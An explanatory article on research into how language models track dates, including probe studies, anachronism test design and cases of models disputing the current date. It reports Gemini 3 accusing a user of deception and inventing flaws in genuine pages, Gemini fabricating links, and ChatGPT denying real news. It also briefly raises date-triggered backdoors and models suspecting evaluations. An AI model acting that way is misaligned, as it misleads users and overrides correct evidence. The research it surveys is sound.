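The 1.7 percent is near the bottom of the range, and the largest Qwen model did far better. In the smaller Gemma model, the tense followed the prompt more often than the stated year did. The scoring is also strict and counts a tense that moved to within a year of the target as a failure. Still, no model in the study reliably adjusted its tense, not even those that always stated the right year.

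Fine-tuning did not solve the problem either. The researchers trained eight versions of OLMo2-1B on requests and replies in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. Seven versions stated the target year exactly, and the eighth was one year off. The year implied by tense matched the target only once, for 2029. It was 2040 for a target of 2041 and 2050 for a target of 2058, but it stayed at 2020 for all four targets before 2020. One plausible reason is that the original training text has many past-tense sentences about the 1990s and 2000s and very few about the 2040s, so fine-tuning had less to overwrite when shifting the year forward. But that doesn't explain why the version with a target of 2223 stayed at 2022.

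The third method edited the model's parameters. One edit changed the stated year to the target in all eight cases, but the tense still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. A second edit, to the links between years and tenses, brought the year implied by tense to within six years of every target, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. One could presumably combine the second edit with a dated system prompt, although each new date would need its own edit.

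A cautious reading is that the model has no single record of the present that the rest of its behaviour depends on. Saying that it believes two different dates would be a stretch. Stating the year and choosing a tense are separate learned responses. When the researchers switched off parts of OLMo2-7B to find where the stated year comes from, the parts that mattered changed with the wording of the question. For tense, the tokens that mattered were consistently those of the year.

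This matters for the tests of prompted cutoffs, which judged models only by their answers. A model could pass by answering correctly for 2018 while much of its other behavior still reflected its training cutoff. A similar mismatch might help explain why Gemini 3 disputed the current year, though that is speculation.

Correct tense would not be enough either: Gemini's overconfident paragraph about rifled guns was in the future tense.

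### Outdated answers that look the same

A model may also have information about dates that doesn't appear in its answer. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal signal that a fact had changed after the model's training cutoff. They used dated records from Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies, and put them to six models.

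The study compares two kinds of wrong answer. In both, the model names someone who left the post before the model's cutoff. If the post has changed hands again since the cutoff, the study calls the answer "stale recall". If it hasn't, the study calls it an "anachronism", a narrower use of the word than usual.

Suppose A coached a team until 2020, B from 2020 to 2023, and C from then on, and someone asks who coaches it in 2026. If a model with a 2022 cutoff names A, that is stale recall, because C took over after the cutoff. If a model with a 2024 cutoff names A, that is an anachronism, because the coach didn't change after the cutoff. Naming B would also be an anachronism for the second model, but it belongs to a separate category for the first, since B was still the coach in 2022. A reader can't tell stale recall from an anachronism by the answer alone, because the only difference is what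 happened after each model's training ended.

Elbadry and colleagues trained a probe for each model to predict whether a fact had changed since its cutoff, using the activations at the start of the model's answer. To stop the probe from relying on the year in the question, they used only questions about years after the cutoff. The probe's score is a logit, which converts to a probability by the same formula as the differences in strength between answers in *Chronologic*. A score of 0 means 50 percent, and positive scores mean that a change is more likely than not. The average scores were:

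| Model | Anachronism | Stale recall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | −5.66 | +4.09 | 9.75 |
| Mistral 7B | −2.35 | +2.81 | 5.16 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.61 | +2.22 | 4.83 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −3.21 | +0.99 | 4.20 |
| Gemma-2 9B | −2.14 | +2.24 | 4.38 |
| Gemma-2 2B | −2.79 | +2.18 | 4.96 |

For Mistral, the two averages correspond to probabilities of about 9 and 94 percent, so the probe was not just reacting to the name of a former office-holder. But the size of the difference is uncertain for some models. Qwen-2.5 produced only 18 stale recalls in the whole dataset, and the researchers set aside just a fifth of the facts for testing.

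Across all test questions, the probe gave a changed fact a higher score than an unchanged one 80 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. Methods based on whether the model's answer seemed correct did little better than chance, as did methods based on its confidence, which can be complete even when it repeats an outdated name.

A model could contain information about changes after its training ended because it could have learned that football clubs replace their coaches often, or that a prime minister's term was nearly over. To test the first possibility, Elbadry and colleagues predicted changes from how often each post had changed holders before the cutoff. This formula ranked a changed fact above an unchanged one 71 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for the probe on the same questions. The probe was also more accurate for facts whose office-holders appear more often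 near dates in a large public collection of training text. The probe seems to draw on fairly specific information about when things happened, which would fit with models learning about time mostly from text that mentions dates.

The researchers also gave identical questions to pairs of models with different cutoffs, choosing facts that had changed between the two. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the score depends on the model and not just on the question. The figure may be too high, though, because one comparison used 985 questions, more than the test set could have supplied, and so may have included facts the probes were trained on.

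It is less clear whether the models use this signal. Elbadry and colleagues conclude that the models store it but don't use it to produce the answer. Their main evidence is that few answers changed when they removed a direction from the activations. None out of 300 changed for Llama-2, and fewer than one in ten changed for Mistral and Llama-3.1. But the direction they removed was the average difference between stale and correct answers, and it had almost nothing in common with the direction the probe reads. Removing the probe's direction would be a more relevant test.

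The signal could be useful even if the model doesn't use it. In a simulation where a system could look up answers to only 20 percent of the questions, choosing them with the probe caught 63 percent of the outdated facts. Choosing them by the model's uncertainty about the first word of its answer caught 45 percent.

The six models in this study have between 2 and 9 billion parameters and cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024, so they are small and old by current standards. van Adrichem and colleagues tried dated prompts on models of up to 27 billion parameters, but they ran their interventions only on OLMo2 models with 1 or 7 billion. Outside researchers can't repeat either study on the strongest commercial models because their parameters are not public. Neither study examined what happens when a model reasons at length before answering, which made a large difference to sorting events.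 Both studies concern the years around a model's cutoff, where training text is plentiful and the present tense is common. A model asked to write as of 1861 has to treat as future a period that nearly all its training text describes as past, and the failed attempts to move OLMo2's tense back even to 1988 suggest that this will be harder.

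## How can a test tell tracking the world from reacting to style?

A model that rejects an iPhone at Iwo Jima may have compared two dates, or it may have reacted to a modern word in an old setting. Researchers have argued for years over the same ambiguity in tests that use board games, street maps and stories to see whether language models contain "world models". Their methods suggest how to build a better anachronism test.

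### What counts as a world model

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) say that a network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a probe, can turn its activations into a simplified description of the world. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not get the same description directly from the input. It counts as causal only if the description helps to determine the output. They don't treat perfect performance as enough, because a program could play tic-tac-toe without mistakes by looking up every position in a table, and they think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game.

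A network might learn a collection of shortcuts instead of tracking the state of the world. Each shortcut would work for some inputs. One might be to flag any gadget that appears near the name of a dead president. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think many networks may combine a world model with shortcuts, and they suspect that general-purpose systems will have at most local world models, which work only for some kinds of input.

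### From Othello to street maps

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. They never told it the rules or showed it a board, yet its top choice of move was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version without games that began with one particular move, and its error rate was 0.02 percent. Probes could read the contents of each square from the model's activations with as little as 1.7 percent error, compared with about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network. When they edited the activations to change the colour of a disc, the predicted moves tended to change to suit the new board.

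Later results have been mixed. Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99 percent accuracy. But Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) gave Othello models small new tasks and found that they generalised mainly from which moves were legal next, not from the whole board. They also trained a model on planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions accurately, but when they retrained it to predict gravitational forces, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one dataset to another.

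A model can also predict well without a coherent map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and a probe could identify the current intersection more than 90 percent of the time. But a map reconstructed from one model's routes included physically impossible streets. When the researchers replaced 1 percent of another model's turns with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent.

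Vafa's group therefore proposed two requirements. The model should allow the same onward directions after two routes that lead to the same place, and different directions after routes that lead to different places. They also showed that a program can pass an easy test without tracking the state of the game. In a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, a program that chooses columns at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time. A test that pairs presidents with inventions from a century later has a similar weakness.

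### Shortcuts in following a story

Tests in ordinary language can be misleading in the same way. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, re-examined a study in which a probe had correctly identified the contents of about 75 percent of beakers after a series of instructions. In 87.6 percent of cases, the beaker hadn't changed or an instruction such as "drain" revealed the answer. The probe was right in 86.8 percent of these easy cases but only 3.1 percent of the other cases.

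Kim and Schuster then wrote a test in which objects move between seven boxes and no single word reveals where they end up. Without further training, only GPT-3.5 models, which were trained on code as well as text, could follow the changes to any real extent. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) report much better results on short stories about people moving objects around. A model with 410 million parameters matched the accuracy of people who had only 40 seconds to read each story, and two models with about 70 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Replacing the objects with invented words or improbable items made little difference, so the models weren't just guessing where such objects usually go.

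Even so, correct answers can come from a fragile method. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that CodeLlama-13B gathered the relevant facts only when it reached the question, rather than keeping an updated record of the boxes as it read. It also handled removals by marking the object as gone from every box, whichever box the instruction named. From this, the researchers predicted a new kind of error. If a hat is in Box 3 and an instruction says to remove the hat from Box 0, the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama left it out 84 percent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49 percent.

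A model might handle anachronisms in a similar way, by marking the iPhone as modern without comparing it with the scene's date. It would then be right about Iwo Jima and every other scene before 2007, but wrong about a scene in 2010. A test that used only scenes from the distant past would not reveal this error.

### Crossing style with content

Research on logic offers a precedent for separating two influences on an answer. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) varied both whether an argument was valid and whether its conclusion was believable. Of 14 models, 12 did better when validity and believability agreed, and the average gap was 10.8 percentage points. The gap was below 2 points for the best models and as high as 46.9 for the weaker ones.

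An anachronism test can do the same with style and content. Here is an invented example with an as-of date of 1924:

| | Possible in 1924 | Impossible in 1924 |
|---|---|---|
| Period style | "The amateur will find that a loop of wire upon a wooden frame answers admirably for the portable set." | "The amateur will find that a ferrite rod answers admirably for the portable set." |
| Modern style | "For a portable radio, a wire loop on a wooden frame is a great option." | "For a portable radio, a ferrite rod is a great option." |

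The correct answer depends only on the column, while a model that reacts to style will give answers that vary by row. The instructions must say that only the content matters, because a modern phrase in a 1924 book is also an anachronism, and a model could otherwise reasonably flag both sentences written in a modern style.

Changing a passage's style can also change its claim, as Underwood and colleagues noted of "real cause" and "primary driver". Passages about concrete objects are therefore a better starting point than explanations, and people should check that each rewritten passage still makes the same claim.

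### A worked example

Suppose a model reads 400 passages, 100 of each of four kinds (all numbers in this example are invented). A "bad" passage contains an anachronism and a "good" one doesn't.

| Style | Bad passages flagged | Good passages flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Period | 40 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 1.39 | 0.95 |

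The model catches 90 percent of the anachronisms in modern style and only 40 percent of those in period style. It also flags far fewer passages without anachronisms when they are in period style, so the lower catch rate may at least partly reflect a tendency to flag old-fashioned prose less often, rather than a weaker ability to judge dates.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, separates these two effects. It assumes that each passage gives the model some amount of evidence for an anachronism and that the model flags the passage if the evidence exceeds a threshold. If H is the share of bad passages flagged and F is the share of good ones flagged, then:

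d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 1.28. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates bad passages from good ones. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the model needs before it flags a passage, and a negative c means it flags readily. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same formulas to study whether language models act at the right times.

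For modern style, d′ is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. For period style, it is −0.25 − (−1.64) = 1.39. The model therefore separates passages with anachronisms from those without about equally well in both styles, but its criterion is −0.64 for modern style and 0.95 for period style. It catches more anachronisms in modern prose because it is more inclined to flag any passage in that style, not because it tracks the dates better.

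If the model had really lost sensitivity, it might have flagged 40 bad passages and 35 good ones in period style. Its d′ would then have been only 0.13, even though it caught the same number of anachronisms.

The difference between 1.28 and 1.39 is too small to interpret. With 100 passages of each kind, it would have to be about 0.6 to be statistically significant. The formula assumes that the evidence varies equally for good and bad passages. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) describes a version that drops this assumption. If the evidence varied 25 percent more for bad passages, the two sensitivities would be about 1.42 and 1.17. Their order would reverse, but the difference would still be too small to interpret.

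A tester can check whether the theory fits by shifting the criterion. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models tell AI-written text from human writing, did this by stating in the prompt that 20, 50 or 80 percent of the texts were by AI. An anachronism test could likewise state different shares of bad passages. If the theory fits, the model should flag more passages as the stated share rises, but its sensitivity should stay about the same.

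### Changing the date and keeping the text

Even in the crossed design, a model might flag "ferrite rod" in either style because it sounds more technical than "wooden frame". To rule this out, the tester can ask about the same passage with two as-of dates, such as 1924 and 1955. The ferrite rod is an anachronism only for 1924, so a flag for 1924 counts as a hit and a flag for 1955 as a false alarm. A model that reacted only to the words would flag them equally often for both dates and have a d′ of zero.

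The tester first has to confirm, in a separate session, that the model knows when ferrite rod antennas appeared. Asking just before the passage would tell the model what to check.

The two requirements from the taxi study also apply to dates. A ferrite rod was equally impossible in 1924 and 1926, so the model should give the same verdict for both. The verdict should also stay the same if the prompt replaces "1924" with "the year Calvin Coolidge won a presidential election". This version is harder because the model has to work out the year first. It also seems a sensible precaution, because OLMo2's choice of tense responded to years in digits but not to named events.

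The last step is to ask about consequences without naming the object, such as how much room the antenna takes up in a portable radio. For 1924, the answer should be something like a large loop of wire, while by 1955 it could be a short rod. The counterfactual cutoff questions about the Tokyo Olympics tested something similar, but they didn't vary the style of the text.

### Cues that could spoil the test

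Famous examples are poor test items because the model may have learned the answers. The example of Lincoln's microphone, for instance, has been online for years as part of BIG-bench. Writing new items or altering old ones helps. Lincoln could have read a telegram before he spoke at Gettysburg, but a model that has memorised the original item might flag that sentence anyway. The Othello researchers dealt with memorisation by removing a quarter of the possible games from training, which isn't practical for a commercial model that has already been trained on most of the web.

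First-use dates can be uncertain, especially for phrases. A ferrite rod is clearly too late for 1924, but "primary driver" was only rare before 1960. A fair test should leave out as-of dates close to an object's introduction and compare how common a phrase was at different times instead of treating its first recorded use as a firm boundary.

Who wrote a passage can also give away the answer. If the good passages come from old books and a language model writes the bad ones, the model being tested could score well just by recognising machine-written prose. Good imitations don't remove the risk, as expert readers showed in a 2025 study by Underwood and colleagues. It is safer to produce all four versions of a passage in the same way, for example by having a person swap one object for another. Using the same text with two as-of dates avoids the problem entirely, because the good and bad cases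 then have the same author.

### Does the answer survive rewording?

A model might also answer a question correctly only because of how it happens to be worded. The best recent evidence on this comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions come in families of four that require the same reasoning but vary the names, order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

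If a model got c of its six answers right, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is:

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If five of the six answers to a question are correct, the result is 5/15, or one-third. Multiplying the results for all four questions in a family gives the chance that 16 answers are all correct. One wrong answer out of 24 therefore reduces a family's score from 100 to 33 percent.

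By this measure, even very accurate models are inconsistent. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.8 percent of single answers right but scored 92.4 percent on whole families. The figures were 95.6 and 80.5 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 91.2 and 63.0 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Refusals account for about 4 points of Opus's shortfall. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing the others in its family. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, which accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three versions combined.

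These figures don't apply directly to anachronisms. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already failed, and most of the wrong answers came from misreading images. They had planned a category for calculations with dates and calendars, but none of its questions passed their quality checks. Still, the results suggest that asking about the ferrite rod in only one wording could mislead us about what a model can do. A better test would use four wordings with two as-of dates each, and count the model as consistent only if it gets all eight versions right repeatedly.

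Changing a familiar question is an especially useful test. In about 8 percent of the wrong answers, models solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of accounting for the change. A model that flags Lincoln's telegram as an anachronism would make the same kind of mistake.

### Is looking up a date a form of tracking?

A reasoning model might pass these tests by writing down that ferrite rods date from the 1940s, noting that the as-of date is 1924, and concluding that the passage is impossible. One could object that this is just looking up dates, like the program with a table of tic-tac-toe positions.

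The comparison with tic-tac-toe is misleading, though. The program needs a stored answer for every position, while a model that compares dates only has to remember when each thing appeared. If it knows the dates of 1,000 inventions, it can answer correctly for any of 200 as-of years. It has never seen nearly all of those 200,000 answers. A world model is supposed to explain this kind of generalisation.

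Even when models answer without written steps, they don't necessarily keep a running record of the world. CodeLlama, for example, assembled the relevant facts only when it reached the question. Tang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning helps because it breaks the text into shorter stretches, so the model's internal marks have less time to fade. If gathering facts on demand counts as tracking when it happens inside the model, it should probably also count when the model writes the facts down.

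It does matter whether the model uses its written reasoning to reach its verdict. A tester could check this with an edit similar to the Othello researchers', changing "1940s" to "1910s" in the reasoning and seeing whether the verdict changes.

The objection is stronger when there is no date to look up. For example, no reference book lists the year when an engineer could be certain that rifled guns would win. A model also needs a reason to check, which a request for a paragraph from 1861 doesn't provide. Testers should therefore report results separately for named objects, for consequences, and for passages the model writes without being warned about anachronisms.

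## What does a model conclude when the present date surprises it?

The tests described so far give the model an as-of date. In ordinary use that date is today, but the model has no clock and often isn't told the date. Its parameters stop changing when training ends, and people then use it for months or years. Its training text therefore lacks the latest products, office-holders and news, and the model can mistake mentions of them for anachronisms.

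### Working out the date without a clock

A model that knows its cutoff can still estimate the date, because two periods separate the cutoff from the present:

present date = training cutoff + delay before release + time since release

Past releases give a good idea of the delay. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, list release dates and stated cutoffs for several dozen models, including these:

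| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | November 2024 | February 2025 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | May 2025 | 4 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | December 2024 | 6 months |
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | March 2024 | 7 months |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | April 2025 | 8 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | August 2024 | 10 months |
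| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2024 | 12 months |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | August 2025 | 13 months |

The time since release varies more. In January 2026, journalists used a version of ChatGPT with a cutoff of September 2024, sixteen months earlier, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Some models stay in use much longer. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on facts running up to September 2026, almost three years after its cutoff.

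A model with a cutoff at the end of January 2025 might be released 3 to 13 months later and asked a question at any time in the two years after release. If every delay within each range is equally likely, the date of the question falls between April 2025 and February 2028, with an average of September 2026. The probabilities are 13 percent for 2025, 49 percent for 2026, 37 percent for 2027 and 1 percent for 2028. The cutoff year is therefore a poor guess, and 2024, the last year the model has read much about, is impossible.

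These assumptions are crude. People probably use a model most while it is new, which would make the earlier dates more likely, and testers use it before release. But it is still unsurprising for a user to say that it is November 2025.

### Models often misstate their own cutoffs

The calculation starts from the model's cutoff, which many models get wrong. Pęzik and colleagues measured cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, about seven for each week. Nobody could reliably have answered these questions before the events happened. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm looked for dates at which a model's average score dropped sharply.

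| Model | Developer's stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
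| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

(For Grok-4's own answer, the study gives November 2023 in one place and October 2023 in another.)

Grok-4 scored about 1.7 on events up to late 2024, a year past the cutoff it gave for itself. More strangely, gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, which was the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5. gpt-oss-120b may have picked up the date from old ChatGPT conversations in its training text, though Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained it to be very cautious about what it knows.

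An error of a year does limited harm. If Grok-4 had started from November 2023 and added the same two periods, its range would have run from February 2024 to December 2026, which includes its release in the summer of 2025. But if gpt-oss-120b had started from September 2021, its range would have ended in October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released it.

The measured dates also have problems. At least eleven models from nine companies have a drop between 19 and 26 February 2023. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops in one model reflect two phases of training, but nine companies are unlikely to have ended a phase in the same week. The questions may have become harder at that point, or the companies may share a web source that has less text from then on. The final drop is more trustworthy, although part of it comes from models declining to answer. Grok-4 refused 6.5 percent of questions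 before its cutoff and 77 percent after it.

The answer also depends on the kind of fact. Qian's group tested models on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Llama 3.3's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, two years before its last drop on news questions, but it kept claiming to know such figures until early 2023. GPT-5 made the opposite error. It picked the right value for 76 percent of the facts that tested recall, but claimed to know only 38 percent of the whole set. Some of that is reasonable caution, since a person who half remembers a share price might pick it out of four options and still say "I don't know".

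### Gemini 3 meets November 2025

The best-known case of a model disputing the date involves Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. He had access to Gemini 3 a day before Google launched it on 18 November 2025 (Hassabis, Kavukcuoglu and Pichai, 2025, *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*). BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that when he told the model the date, it replied that he was trying to trick it.

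Karpathy gave Gemini news articles, images and search results, and it rejected all of them as fakes. It claimed that he had used generative AI, listed the "dead giveaways" in genuine Wikipedia entries, and cited tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs that they were AI-generated. Karpathy's own account appears in a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*.

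Then Karpathy noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, Gemini looked up the news and reversed its position. "My internal clock was wrong," it wrote, and it apologised for "gaslighting" him. It also remarked on news it had just found, such as Nvidia's $4.54 trillion value and the Philadelphia Eagles' win over the Kansas City Chiefs in the February 2025 Super Bowl. Google's developer guide *Prompt design strategies* gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 3 Flash, a model in the same family, so the game may have taken place just after Gemini's training data ended.

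In one sense Gemini was good at detecting anachronisms. If the year had been 2024, an article about the events of November 2025 would have been a forgery by Bentham's test, or fiction. Gemini's mistake was to set the as-of date at 2024, after which each new article looked like more evidence of a hoax. The "giveaways" are a more serious failure, because Gemini invented flaws in genuine pages.

Trusting a search more than a pasted article makes some sense, since a user can easily forge the article but not the search results. Karpathy also thought he might have received an earlier version with a stale system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini was giving its developer's instructions more weight than a user's claims, which developers generally want. Nobody has published the prompt, so this exchange alone can't settle why Gemini kept rejecting the correct date.

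### One odd conversation or a pattern?

The problem also appeared outside Karpathy's test. Mowshowitz describes several cases from Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI and asked Gemini 3 to edit it. The system prompt correctly gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, Gemini treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date", partly because it mentioned GPT-5, which Gemini took to be imaginary. The reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and gave no sign that Gemini had treated the newsletter as fiction.

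Blair's cases are more informative than Karpathy's because the correct date was in the prompt and Gemini still discounted it. They also show that a normal-looking answer can hide the error. Another user reported similar behavior in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a coding tool, where Gemini sometimes discounted even web search results. Search therefore doesn't always solve the problem as neatly as it did for Karpathy.

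Gemini 2.5 had already made the same mistake. *Time craziness from the past*, a March 2025 post on Google's developer forum, describes how the model kept giving the month as May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, another user reported a note in the model's reasoning that attributed dates in 2025 to a faulty computer clock. When the user asked about this, Gemini's reply included an apology but then placed April 2025 about a year in the future.

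These reports come from different people over many months, so the behaviour recurs. They don't show how common it is, because people post about strange conversations and not about ordinary ones.

Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini on so many evaluations that it came to expect them everywhere. Much of this expectation may have a simpler explanation. In text from before 2025, nearly every mention of November 2025 comes from a forecast, a schedule or a story, so a model trained on that text would learn that writing set in late 2025 is hypothetical. One could test this by giving Gemini prompts with no clue to the date and checking whether it still suspects an evaluation.

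### No record of an event

A model can also reject true news without being wrong about the year. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning the magazine *WIRED* asked the free versions of several chatbots why. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed sensational headlines for the user's confusion. Perplexity, an AI search service, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation. Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* notes that Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

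ChatGPT seems to have treated the lack of any record as evidence that the event had not happened. Bayes's rule shows when that is justified:

odds after = odds before × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it did not happen)

An invasion well before the cutoff would almost certainly have left a record in the training text. If the chance of it leaving none is 1 in 100, a missing record divides the odds that it happened by 100. For an invasion after the cutoff, the record would be missing with probability 1 whether or not it happened, so its absence doesn't change the odds. The training text would still show that countries rarely seize each other's presidents, which is a reason to doubt the invasion and run a search, but not to deny it outright.

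Columbia Journalism Review's article attributes the failure to the decision not to search. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between. Perplexity's spokesperson said its system had flagged the question as probable fraud. In both cases, the software around the model, which helps decide how much effort a question gets, may have been partly at fault.

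Fact-checking scores also fall for recent claims. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 70.07 percent on claims from before 2024 to 48.74 percent on its most recent set. Accuracy counts both rejected true claims and accepted false claims as errors, so the figure doesn't show which mistake was more common.

### Have newer models stopped doing this?

Some models in use in 2026 still made the error. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool asked for references to support claims about a war and got broken links that Gemini had made up. Its explanation was that 2026 had not happened yet. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links.

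A less obvious version of the problem is widespread and better measured. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found that at least 20 had information about the reform. When asked which province an old address belonged to, with no date in the question, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11 percent of their answers. Some of the 14 did so every time when the question began with a recent month ("as of ..."), so they had the new information but usually answered using the old provinces unless the question included a date.

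Putting the date in the system prompt, the usual way to give it to a model, worked badly. In a follow-up test on 80 addresses with reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province 68 to 100 percent of the time. Even with reasoning on, GPT-6 did so in at least 70 percent of cases. When reasoning was on and the date was in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave the old province alone. A tool for looking up the date also helped little. With reasoning off, five of six models never called it. The sixth, GPT-6-Luna, called it for 29 percent of the questions and then gave the old province every time.

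The wording of the questions explains part of this. An address that includes an abolished district can prompt a model to answer from the period when the district existed. When Phan and Nguyen used the wards' new names instead, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named the new province first in 85 to 93 percent of answers. But a DeepSeek model still gave the old province for 82 percent of the new names that had also existed before the reform.

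Developers have responded mostly with instructions. Google's guide advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to state its cutoff and add the sentence "Remember it is 2026 this year." Others build the date into the template that wraps every conversation. Muse-Glimmer, an open model from Meta, gave the correct new province 55 percent of the time with its standard template, which states its cutoff and today's date, and 9 percent of the time without those lines. However, Phan and Nguyen cite a study in which changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores by up to 14 points on benchmarks unrelated to time.

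Search has also improved. *AX is the New AEO* (Kaya, 2026) reports that the share of ChatGPT's web-searching runs with searches tied to the current year rose from 6 to 87 percent between January and May 2026. That should prevent many outdated answers if the model treats the results as genuine.

### Accepting any date at all

The opposite mistake is to accept whatever date the prompt contains, as the small OLMo2 model did when it repeated back almost any year in its system prompt. Its training text ran to 2023, so the present year could not be earlier than that. A model's knowledge sets a firm lower limit on the present date but no firm upper limit, because later dates only become less likely. A sensible model would more readily accept a date three years after its cutoff than one three years before.

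Claude Opus 5.5 did not keep to this limit in the Vietnamese test. On one set of 80 questions, it named only the old province in 6 percent of its answers when the prompt gave no date. When the system prompt gave the date as 1 January 2025, six months before the reform, the figure rose to at least 80 percent. The model's training data evidently covered the July 2025 reform, so the date had to be false. But Phan and Nguyen had asked for only a name, which left no room to dispute the date, and Opus may have taken it as a request to answer as of that day.

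A model can also accept a stated date and still use information from after it, as in the forecasting tests. When Qian and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to assume an earlier date and predict the next month's figures, the share of answers that included a claim to already know the outcome fell from 39 to 1 percent, but accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 percent.

Accepting dates too easily can also be a security problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues point out that someone could train hidden behaviour into a model and trigger it later by changing the year in the prompt. Yet developers need models to accept dates, since a model can't check the calendar and the system prompt is usually right. They also want models to answer as of 2018 on request. Keeping "today is" separate from "answer as of" in prompts would help, because only the first is a claim that can be false.

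Even a correct instruction can go out of date. If a developer pasted Google's sentence into an app in 2026 and never updated it, the app will give the model the wrong year from January 2027.

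## What can anachronism tests tell us about situational awareness?

Working out the present date is only one part of situational awareness. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland et al., 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and connects these facts to itself (self-locating knowledge).

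They explain self-locating knowledge with an example in which Brad Pitt wakes up with severe amnesia and reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He knows some facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is Brad Pitt. If he reads that Brad Pitt must take medicine every day, he won't look for the medicine until he suspects that the story is about him.

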